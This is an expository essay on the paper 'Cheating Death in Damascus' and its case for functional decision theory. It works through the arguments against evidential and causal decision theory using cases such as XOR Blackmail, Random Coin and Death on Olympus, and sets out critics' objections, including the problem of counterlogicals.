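# "Cheating Death in Damascus": the argument for functional decision theory and its publication in a philosophy journal

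## What dispute does the paper enter?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that its two leading theories both fail. They propose a third, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent picks the output of her decision procedure that would go with the best outcome. Benjamin Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, when the two first presented the paper in 2017. MIRI had a practical reason to study decision theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that people who cannot state what the best decision is in theory are probably not ready to build machines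 that look for it in practice.

### Two rules for choosing

In a decision problem, an agent picks one of several acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. The act and the state together determine the outcome. Her credences are her degrees of confidence, expressed as probabilities, and her utilities are numbers for how good or bad she finds each outcome. She rates an act by its expected utility, which she calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

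*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, a blog post for newcomers, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. A dry walk is worth 10 without the umbrella and 8 with it, and a wet walk is worth −5 without it and 2 with it. If the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home.

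That sum is easy because the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether you take an umbrella. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by Wolfgang Schwarz, a student considers two states, one in which she will pass her exam and one in which she won't, and concludes that she is better off not studying in either case. She wrongly treats the result as already settled, when the probability of passing has to vary with whether she studies. Philosophers disagree about which kind of link between an act and a state should make the state's probability vary with the act.

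Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. In the notation of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent maximises

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(o[a,s])

Here o[a,s] is the outcome of doing act a in state s, u gives its utility, and the sum is over all states. P(s | a) is the agent's credence in s given that she does a. Any correlation between a and s affects this credence, whatever the reason for the correlation.

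Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Its formula differs in one place:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) u(o[a,s])

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. To work out do(Act = a), the agent erases every arrow that leads into her act, sets the act to a, and traces the change along the arrows that lead out of it. Everything else in the diagram keeps its earlier probability. A low barometer reading is good evidence of a storm, so P(storm | low reading) is high. But pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause a storm, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm.

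The two rules recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or B alone. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take B alone, and she has now left.

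If utility is measured in dollars, an EDT agent values taking B alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both boxes at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes only B. A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already filled B or left it empty, and that her choice has no causal effect on its contents. If her credence that B is full is p, then taking B alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. She takes both because that is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

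Two-boxers imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will want the agent to take both boxes. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and the dispute has continued for decades. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle it. Its authors look instead for cases where they think one answer is plainly right.

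### The termite letter

Their case against EDT starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 complaint that the theory amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". They illustrate it with a problem called XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means "one or the other, but not both"). Soares and Fallenstein had devised the original version, in which a researcher asks a stock-trading AI for $100 million amid rumours of a scandal that would cost it $150 million.

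In the later version an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

(i) the house has no termites, and the agent will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter;

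(ii) the house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter sets out this condition. Suppose it arrives. Should she pay?

An EDT agent reasons that, since the letter came, either (i) or (ii) must hold. If she pays, (i) holds, so P(termites | pay) = 0 and paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, (ii) holds, so P(termites | refuse) = 1 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000. She therefore pays. A CDT agent reasons that paying can't affect whether she has termites, because they were either in the walls before the letter came or not. Her current credence in an infestation, q, is therefore the same under do(pay) and do(refuse). Paying is worth −$1,000,000q − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000q, so she refuses.

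The cost of the EDT agent's habit is clear when we consider the situation before any letter arrives. Suppose 1% of houses have termites.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Disposed to refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Termites are equally common in both rows. The disposition changes only who gets the letter. Payers get it when their houses are sound, and they spend an average of $990 as a result. Soares describes the choice this way in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, a wiki entry on the same case, objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail, because the predictor threatens nobody. She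 can go round town collecting $1,000 from every EDT agent whose house is sound, while anyone who would refuse gets, at worst, a free warning about termites.

The correspondent suspected that the puzzle came from assuming a perfect predictor. Soares replied that 99% accuracy would be enough, and the arithmetic confirms this. If 1% of houses have termites and errors are equally likely in either direction, an agent who holds the letter has a credence in termites of about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so she still pays under EDT. Soares added that 51% accuracy would probably be enough if the termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. A termite cost of $1,000,000 is slightly too low for this, but $1.3 million would be enough.

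### Can a defender of EDT answer?

The older textbook case against EDT is the Smoking Lesion. In this hypothetical, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. A CDT agent who would enjoy a cigarette smokes it, while an EDT agent apparently abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Most people find that silly.

Ellery Eells offered evidentialists a reply, the "tickle defence". The lesion can affect the agent's choice only by giving her a taste for smoking, and she can notice that taste (the tickle) before she decides. Once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger makes the more general claim that sophisticated agents can break correlations between states and acts by introspecting their own beliefs and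 desires.

This is why Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR Blackmail, the termite case. They note that the Smoking Lesion needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and that XOR Blackmail is immune to the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in the companion paper *Functional Decision Theory*, are blunter and call the Smoking Lesion "badly confused". In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that frightens the agent would not exist among people like her. They argue that the termite letter works even on an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge, because the bad news in refusing comes from the condition for sending the letter and not from some desire she has overlooked. Requiring "ratification", Richard Jeffrey's test that an act should still look best once the agent expects to perform it, does not help either, because paying still looks best to an agent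 who expects to pay.

Self-knowledge can even make things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. She believes that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has scrambled her brain, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check. Under EDT she takes the $1, which keeps her belief true.

The claim of immunity to the tickle defence is less secure than it looks, though. The causal diagram for XOR Blackmail in the journal manuscript shows a "predisposition" behind both the forecast and the payment. Suppose the predictor reads only that predisposition and the agent can read it too. If she finds herself disposed to pay, and the letter has come, she already knows that her house is sound. Refusing would then no longer be evidence of termites, so the tickle defence would apply again. To block it, the predictor has to track the final act, including any last-minute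 change of mind, so that the agent can't work out the forecast by introspection before she acts.

Evidentialists have developed this argument in detail. Huttegger argues that the tickle defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem on a proper model of rational deliberation, and Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends that framework. But an evidentialist who accepts this defence takes both boxes, as CDT recommends, and so loses the million that made EDT attractive.

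A bolder evidentialist would just pay the $1,000. She already has the letter, so she would dismiss averages that include people who never got one. Among those who did get it, everyone who paid lost $1,000 and everyone who refused lost $1,000,000. Soares's correspondent leaned this way, holding that refusing is the best strategy at the outset but paying is best once the letter has come. Soares answered that paying has no effect on the termites and so just wastes $1,000. That is true, but it will not persuade someone who denies that only effects matter. The figures in the table are a stronger objection, because an EDT agent would accept them herself if asked before the predictor made her forecast. At that point, the agent would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. It is awkward to follow a rule that one would pay to be free of, although CDT agents are in the same position before Newcomb's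 problem, where they would gladly bind themselves to take one box.

Levinstein has since offered what he considers a better case against EDT. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) still count XOR Blackmail against EDT but wanted an example without an exotic predictor. In theirs, captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. A lamp then flashes in each of two rounds, red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever the prisoner sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always decides the same way. If he refuses, a red flash means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the flash he sees may be rigged, so his credence in torture is lower, between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he therefore pays,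 even though this only spoils his evidence and has no effect on the coin. The example relies on a disputed assumption about how people should weigh evidence when they may have lost memories. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on one rival view, under which paying brings the prisoner no better news.

### Where the third theory came from

FDT took shape almost entirely outside universities, largely on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher at MIRI, started in 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there on 13 August of that year, remarking that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing his own "timeless decision theory" any time soon. Dai asked readers to imagine being a program and to consider what happens if it returns one output instead of another. Its output also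 affects every other program that calls it or computes the same thing by different means.

Dai's program also still considers possibilities that its evidence has ruled out, which is why the approach was later named "updateless decision theory". In Dai's example, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who sees heads and considers only that outcome keeps the $100. Dai's program pays, because an agent who would pay on heads gains an average of $4,950 more across the two outcomes than one who wouldn't.

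Yudkowsky replied within a week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which summarises the theory in one sentence telling the agent to choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky (2010) then developed the idea in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which extends causal diagrams to represent the agent as a computation correlated with other computations elsewhere. An agent following this theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem. *New paper*, MIRI's 2017 announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presents FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and as the successor to timeless decision theory, which had "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

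In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) credit both men and name three academic philosophers with related ideas. David Gauthier argued in 1994 that keeping a costly assurance can be rational when giving it sincerely leaves the agent better off. Under Christopher Meacham's 2010 "cohesive" decision theory, the agent does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anyone made predictions about her. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of CDT that recommends taking one box. It is so unorthodox that Levinstein and Soares list it as the one possible exception they know of to their case against causal theories.

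## Why do the authors reject causal decision theory, and what do they propose?

Levinstein and Soares consider CDT an improvement on EDT because it gets the termite letter right. But they object that a CDT agent overlooks some of the ways the world depends on her choice. They argue this with three stories in which Death predicts where a traveller will be.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the Death in Damascus story to decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because the appointment in his book was for Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces the story through a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham back to the ninth century or earlier.

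*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds prices to the story. The traveller values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs her $1. Death chose his city yesterday and can't change it now. She will die if she is in the same city as Death tomorrow, and she knows that he is a perfect predictor (the problem also works with a nearly perfect one).

Her choice has no causal effect on where Death is, so under CDT she holds his location fixed while she compares her options. But her opinion about his location depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so fleeing looks far better. Yet once she notices this, she should expect to flee and therefore expect Death to be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Whichever city she settles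 on, she has reason to prefer the other. According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper thought this was the correct result, since neither choice still looks best once the agent expects to make it.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, proposed a solution in 2012. He argued that an agent should not act on her estimates until they reflect all the relevant evidence freely available to her. Her latest estimate is itself such evidence, because it bears on what she will do and therefore on where Death will be. So she should revise her credences a little, recalculate, and continue until nothing changes. If p is her credence that she will stay, staying is worth $1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000p − $1. These are equal when 2,000p = 1,001. Her credence ends up at 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing, and she values each option at $499.50.

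Joyce says that at equilibrium the agent may pick either city. Frank Arntzenius reaches the same equilibrium in *No Regrets* (2007) by defending the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Levinstein and Soares read him as holding that CDT settles only what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation, and they object that a decision theory ought to guide action. Armendt reads him as advising the agent to choose at random, using the equilibrium odds. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such problems this advice rests on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Armendt doubts that anyone has to reach the equilibrium. He thinks CDT gives correct advice at every moment of deliberation, given what the agent believes at that moment, and that someone who sees where the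 deliberation is heading can "just pick".

The traveller values both options at $499.50, but she is still certain to die, and slightly less than half the time she also spends a dollar on the journey. The LessWrong wiki entry *Death in Damascus* records a sharper form of this objection, which Yudkowsky put to Joyce in conversation. In it, the traveller is offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. At the equilibrium she gives herself about an even chance of surviving, so she values the ticket at about $5.50 and buys it, although she can work out beforehand that it will never pay out.

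One forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, tries to show that this is inconsistent. In its version, the agent names a probability x of fleeing, and a random process then determines whether she flees. Death foresees both x and the result of the process. The agent can see that every x leads to certain death plus an average travel cost of x dollars, so she names zero and stays. The post concludes that the extra step changes the advice even though it makes no causal difference. I suspect a causalist wouldn't accept that it changes the advice.

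Joyce's agent lets her leanings inform her opinion about where Death is, then holds that opinion fixed while she compares her options, whereas the post requires her to revise it separately for each value of x.

### A coin that Death can't predict

The second case, Random Coin, comes from *Dicing with Death*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free. A stranger offers to sell the traveller a fair coin for $1, which she can toss to choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but he can predict how it lands no better than chance. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts her choice perfectly, even if she decides by tossing a coin in her head.

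Under CDT the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, wherever Death is. Staying is worth $1,000 times her credence that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $1,000 times her credence that he is in Damascus. Those two values add up to $1,000, so at least one is always $500 or more. A CDT agent therefore never buys the coin, even though half of those who buy it survive and everyone who declines dies.

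Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a firm defender of CDT would decline to buy in real life. They concede that the case works only against versions of CDT such as Joyce's and Arntzenius's, and that some other version might recommend buying.

Schwarz, who calls himself a friend of CDT, replied to Ahmed in a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*. If deliberation ends in a tie, something has to break it, and to the agent the tie-break looks like chance. So the result depends on what Death can foresee. With survival worth 10, the averages are:

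| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does worse than CDT in the first two rows, and Ahmed's argument depends on the third. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there after all. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee how her indecision ends, so any definite choice looks better to her than remaining undecided. But no definite choice is stable. If she is sure she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better, because it saves the fee. CDT may then permit no option at all, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward". He suggests that the theory could still rank unstable decisions by how good each looks to an agent who has made it, and buying the coin comes first on that ranking. This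 could be the version of CDT that Levinstein and Soares allowed for. Schwarz has acknowledged elsewhere that problems without an equilibrium need a further answer, and that he isn't sure what it should be.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, objects to the story itself. Lu questions how Death can tell how the traveller's deliberation will end if she can't tell herself. He might simulate her reasoning, but that would only get him to the 50–50 tie. If he can't foresee how she will break the tie, she has no reason to pay for a coin when she can toss her own for free.

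This objection doesn't establish that Death can't foresee what the traveller can't. Levinstein and Soares stipulate that her mental coin is only pseudo-random, so Death can predict it even though she can detect no pattern. A simulation that included whatever process in her brain breaks the tie would be enough. Armendt's complaint about such problems is harder to dismiss. He remarks that forbidding or penalising random choices restricts the agent's options from outside, and the CDT agent does badly here only under that restriction.

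Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties reads the kicker's muscles as she shoots, and she has a gadget that would randomise her shot but leave a small scar. She should use it, and CDT agrees, because it makes the information he is about to use unreliable. In the second, he picks his side when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now give her a scar and no benefit, and that the same is true of Ahmed's coin. But if the goalkeeper's record holds for kickers who choose their side and not for those who randomise, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and the others almost never. A reader who shares Lu's intuition may just be doubting the record. Lu accepts that CDT agents would fare badly against Death, but blames their circumstances.

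### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares designed their third case to be a problem for every standard version of CDT, however it handles ties. The traveller may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1.

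| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is causally dominated because it does worse than either city in every column. It therefore has the lowest expected utility under CDT whatever the traveller believes about Death, and further deliberation cannot change that. Carl, the CDT agent in the paper, goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets 0. An agent who climbs also meets Death, but gets 500.

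EDT recommends the climb, since climbing is good evidence that Death is on Olympus. Levinstein and Soares think this is the right answer for the wrong reason, because the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to pay the termite blackmailer. They want a theory that takes into account the link between the traveller's choice and Death's location but ignores the link between paying and termites.

### Functional decision theory

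They first explain the idea with a pair of psychological twins in separate rooms, who can each cooperate or defect. Each would most like to defect while the other cooperates, but prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A CDT agent defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting is better for her whatever the twin does. An FDT agent reasons that her twin is working through the same decision procedure, or something very close to it, so both would take whichever action it returned. She cooperates because she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

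The two choices have a subjunctive dependence, meaning they would vary together because both reflect the output of the same function, although neither causes the other. The order of events doesn't matter, so a predictor could work out the agent's choice before she was born and the prediction would still depend on what her procedure returns.

Formally, FDT differs from CDT in where the agent intervenes. She maximises

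U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) u(o[a,s])

P is her credence function, and G is a diagram of what depends on what, like CDT's causal diagrams but with logical dependence included. FDT(P,G) stands for the output of her decision procedure given P and G. In CDT's diagram for Damascus, the traveller's predisposition leads to both her act and Death's location. She cuts the arrow into her act, so changing the act leaves Death where he was. In FDT's diagram, she instead sets the output of the procedure, which has arrows to both her act and Death's location, so both change. Levinstein and Soares's slogan for this is: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The theory still tells her which act to perform, not which procedure to have. In the 2017 exchange, MIRI briefly described her as looking for the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

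In Death in Damascus, setting the output to "stay" puts Death in Damascus and has a value of 0, while setting it to "flee" puts him in Aleppo and has a value of −$1. The FDT agent therefore stays, and dies without losing the dollar. In Random Coin she buys the coin, because buying it is worth $499 and choosing either city without it is worth nothing. On Olympus the three outputs are worth 0, 0 and 500, so Fiona, the FDT agent in the paper, starts to climb.

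This also works if Death consults a reliable appointment book instead of running a copy of her, because what is written in the book then depends on her procedure too. A bare statistical link, without that dependence, would not be enough. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling how the agent decides, FDT gives the two choices the same values as EDT, and an FDT agent takes one box. But suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both, because the prediction does not depend on her procedure. An EDT agent who knows her own eye colour would do the same, so this example does not separate the two theories.

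In XOR Blackmail, the predictor's decision to send the letter depends on the agent's procedure, but whether she has termites does not. Her credence in termites, q, is therefore the same whether she sets the procedure's output to "pay" or "refuse". Levinstein and Soares value paying at −$1,001,000q − $1,000(1 − q) and refusing at −$1,000,000q, so she refuses. The first figure contains a small error. An agent who would pay never gets the letter if she has termites, so she loses $1,000,000, not $1,001,000. With the correction, paying is worse by $1,000(1 − q) instead of $1,000, and refusing is still better unless she is certain she has termites.

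All of these verdicts assume that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a fixed procedure returned a different output than it does. The authors admit that nobody has a full theory of such questions.

### Is Olympus any clearer than Newcomb?

Levinstein and Soares describe the verdicts in their own cases as relatively unambiguous, unlike the verdict in Newcomb's problem. That is doubtful for Olympus. In both problems a predictor rewards people who choose a causally dominated option. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both boxes. In Olympus, a friend who could see where Death is waiting would send Fiona to a city without him, and would never tell her to climb. When Fiona meets Death on the summit, either city would have given her $1,000 instead of $500. Anyone who finds this reasoning decisive for taking both boxes has the same reason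 not to climb.

The one real difference is that a two-boxer is content with his choice when he makes it, whereas Carl, on his way to Aleppo, wishes he were staying in Damascus. That makes Carl's position look confused. But when he reconsiders, he only ever prefers the other city. If he is sure Death is in Damascus, for example, Aleppo is worth 1,000 to him, staying is worth 0 and climbing is worth −1. The instability is a reason to worry about how CDT chooses between the cities, but it doesn't support climbing.

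Spohn's version of CDT, which may be an exception in the Olympus case, also recommends taking one box, as expected if the two cases must be treated alike.

The remaining argument for climbing is that Fiona gets 500 and Carl gets 0. One-boxers have always argued from results in this way. Weatherson (2024) replies in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that such arguments prove little, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. He constructs a case in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. The size of Fiona's advantage also depends on the ban on unpredictable choices. If Carl had a free coin that Death couldn't foresee, he could toss it to choose between the cities and survive half the time, which is worth exactly 500.

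Random Coin is the better argument to put to a two-boxer. Neither city dominates the coin, since the coin sometimes saves a traveller who would have died in that city. A two-boxer can therefore buy the coin and keep the dominance principle that led her to take both boxes. But a causalist can also accept the verdict and repair causal decision theory, as Schwarz's ranking would. No such repair is possible for Olympus, though a two-boxer would have to give up dominance to accept its verdict.

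There may be independent grounds for giving it up. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses another of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She bets on the proposition that they determine her not to raise her arm. If she raises it, she wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Raising her arm pays more whether the proposition is true or false, and she can't affect the past or the laws. But if she raises it, the proposition is false, so she is sure to lose $1. If she keeps it down, the proposition is true, so she is sure to win $1. Ahmed and Kment both say she should keep it down.

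Kment concludes that the dominance principle should be restricted. On his account, an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, use CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by her credence in each assumption. A traveller following this rule would climb Olympus if she were certain that such facts had determined her choice, and stay below if she were certain that they hadn't. Whether Death had a copy of her decision procedure would not matter in itself.

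## Does functional decision theory survive the objections?

To apply FDT, an agent needs a diagram of what depends on what. The diagram is fairly obvious in Death in Damascus, but Levinstein and Soares also discuss two cases where it isn't. In those cases, FDT's verdict depends on which diagram they choose.

### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

In Psychopath Button, a problem the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You think the world would be better without them, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die. A CDT agent assumes that pressing can't change whether she is a psychopath. But the more she expects to press, the more confident she becomes that she is one, and the less she wants to press. On Joyce's account, she ends up nearly certain that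 she won't press, though she may still do so with a small probability.

The FDT agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus* never presses the psychopath button. The paper assumes that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways, so whether she is one depends on what her decision procedure returns. That is a reasonable view of psychopathy, but the verdict depends entirely on it. A footnote mentions an alternative diagram, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. Her procedure's output would then have no bearing on whether she is a psychopath, and FDT would recommend pressing the button if the risk that she is one were low enough.

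Murder Lesion, which Joyce discussed in 2012, is an alleged counterexample to FDT. You have a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 because he would retaliate against the country, and not shooting is worth 0. One in five people has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit.

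If q is the agent's credence that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40q under CDT. At first q is 0.2, so shooting is worth 2 and she leans towards it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, compared with one in nineteen of those who don't, so leaning towards shooting raises q. She reaches equilibrium when q is 0.25 and both options are worth 0.

The 2019 manuscript concludes that CDT agents shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation. This confuses an agent's credence that she has the lesion, q, with her credence that she will shoot, p. Since q = (2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p), q equals 0.25 when p is 9/28, or about 0.32. The two credences would match if the lesion and shooting always went together. The manuscript also gives CDT agents an average payoff of −7.5 when the correlation is nearly perfect. If a fifth of them have the lesion, that can't be right, because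 the average would be −6 even if all of those agents shot and nobody else did. Correcting these errors doesn't save CDT, since −6 is still worse than the 0 that agents get by never shooting.

FDT is harder to apply here. Its output is fixed once its inputs are, so the lesion can't change it and must influence the act in some other way, which the story doesn't specify. Levinstein and Soares suppose that people are born with either a shooting procedure or an abstaining one. People with the lesion have the shooting procedure with probability x, and people without it have the abstaining procedure with probability x. Either procedure acts automatically with probability y and otherwise follows FDT. FDT therefore affects the act only in the remaining 1 − y of cases, where the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Shooting in those cases adds (1 − y)(0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y to her expected utility,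 so FDT recommends it.

They admit that this is only one way to fill in the story. This version also conflicts with the story's figures if everyone in the population follows FDT, because then only the automatic abstainers don't shoot. They make up (1 − x)y of the people with the lesion, which must be 0.2, and xy of the people without it, which must be 0.9. Adding the two gives y = 1.1, which is impossible because y is a probability. Soares seems to have known of difficulties like this. In the 2017 exchange that MIRI published, he says that on some natural readings of Murder Lesion FDT "forces a contradiction", and that the paper leaves those readings out.

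Levinstein and Soares grant that agents who shoot may end up worse off on average than agents who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That is fair given their diagram. But they also criticize CDT because its agents do predictably worse than people who never shoot, and a CDT agent could offer the same excuse.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. So when an FDT agent considers the different outputs her procedure might return, all but one are mathematically impossible. Claims about what would be true if the procedure returned one of those impossible outputs are counterlogicals, and "Cheating Death in Damascus" admits that it lacks a full theory of them.

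Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why this gap is serious. The essay criticises the companion paper, which Schwarz had refereed, but the objection applies to both papers because they rely on the same kind of supposition. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. In this kind of reasoning, a mathematical falsehood implies everything. An FDT agent who reasoned this way about Newcomb's problem would have to accept that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

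She could try to block these inferences by supposing the one falsehood and leaving the rest of arithmetic alone. But then she is certain of axioms that rule out what she is supposing, and her credences no longer obey the laws of probability. This is especially a problem for the companion paper, which uses a theorem of Joyce's that assumes those laws. *Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't use the theorem, but its formula still weights outcomes by probabilities. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can assume that its answers to other problems stay the same. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

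Levinstein and Soares reply that on any adequate theory, copies of the same function would return the same output, and that this is enough to settle their cases. Their reply is plausible when Death runs an exact copy of the traveller, but less so when he has only a rough model of her.

Soares's other defence, in the MIRI exchange, is that everyone has this problem. He argues that a deterministic agent will do only one thing, so she has to reason about impossibilities whenever she compares her options, and the only question is which ones to imagine. Schwarz disagrees, because a causalist who imagines taking one box imagines an ordinary possible situation in which her deliberation comes out that way. He suggests that an FDT agent could do something similar by supposing "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is not a mathematical claim. This would remove the impossibility, but she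 would still need to know what else would be true if she were that kind of agent, and which of those things should count in her decision.

The philosopher William MacAskill raised similar objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He too mainly criticised the companion paper, though he had also read a revised version of this one. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments that CDT has to deal with counterlogicals as well. He argued that physics is mathematics, so asking what would happen if a physical system were different means asking about a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter objected that one can describe a system mathematically and still ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

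Like FDT, CDT starts from a diagram that somebody has to supply, and it isn't obvious that causal diagrams are easier to learn. A robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers. Still, someone can test a causal diagram by pushing the barometer needle and watching for a storm, while FDT's diagram can't be tested this way because nobody can make a function return a different value for the same input.

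### When do two systems run the same procedure?

Even with a theory of counterlogicals, an FDT agent would need to know which other things in the world are computing her procedure. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its minus sign means what ours does, it computes the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same answers as ours. MacAskill thinks that the calculators are just two physical processes, and that the computation each one performs is a matter of interpretation.

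He adds that most definitions of computation allow one process to carry out many computations at once. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's procedure, and then she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

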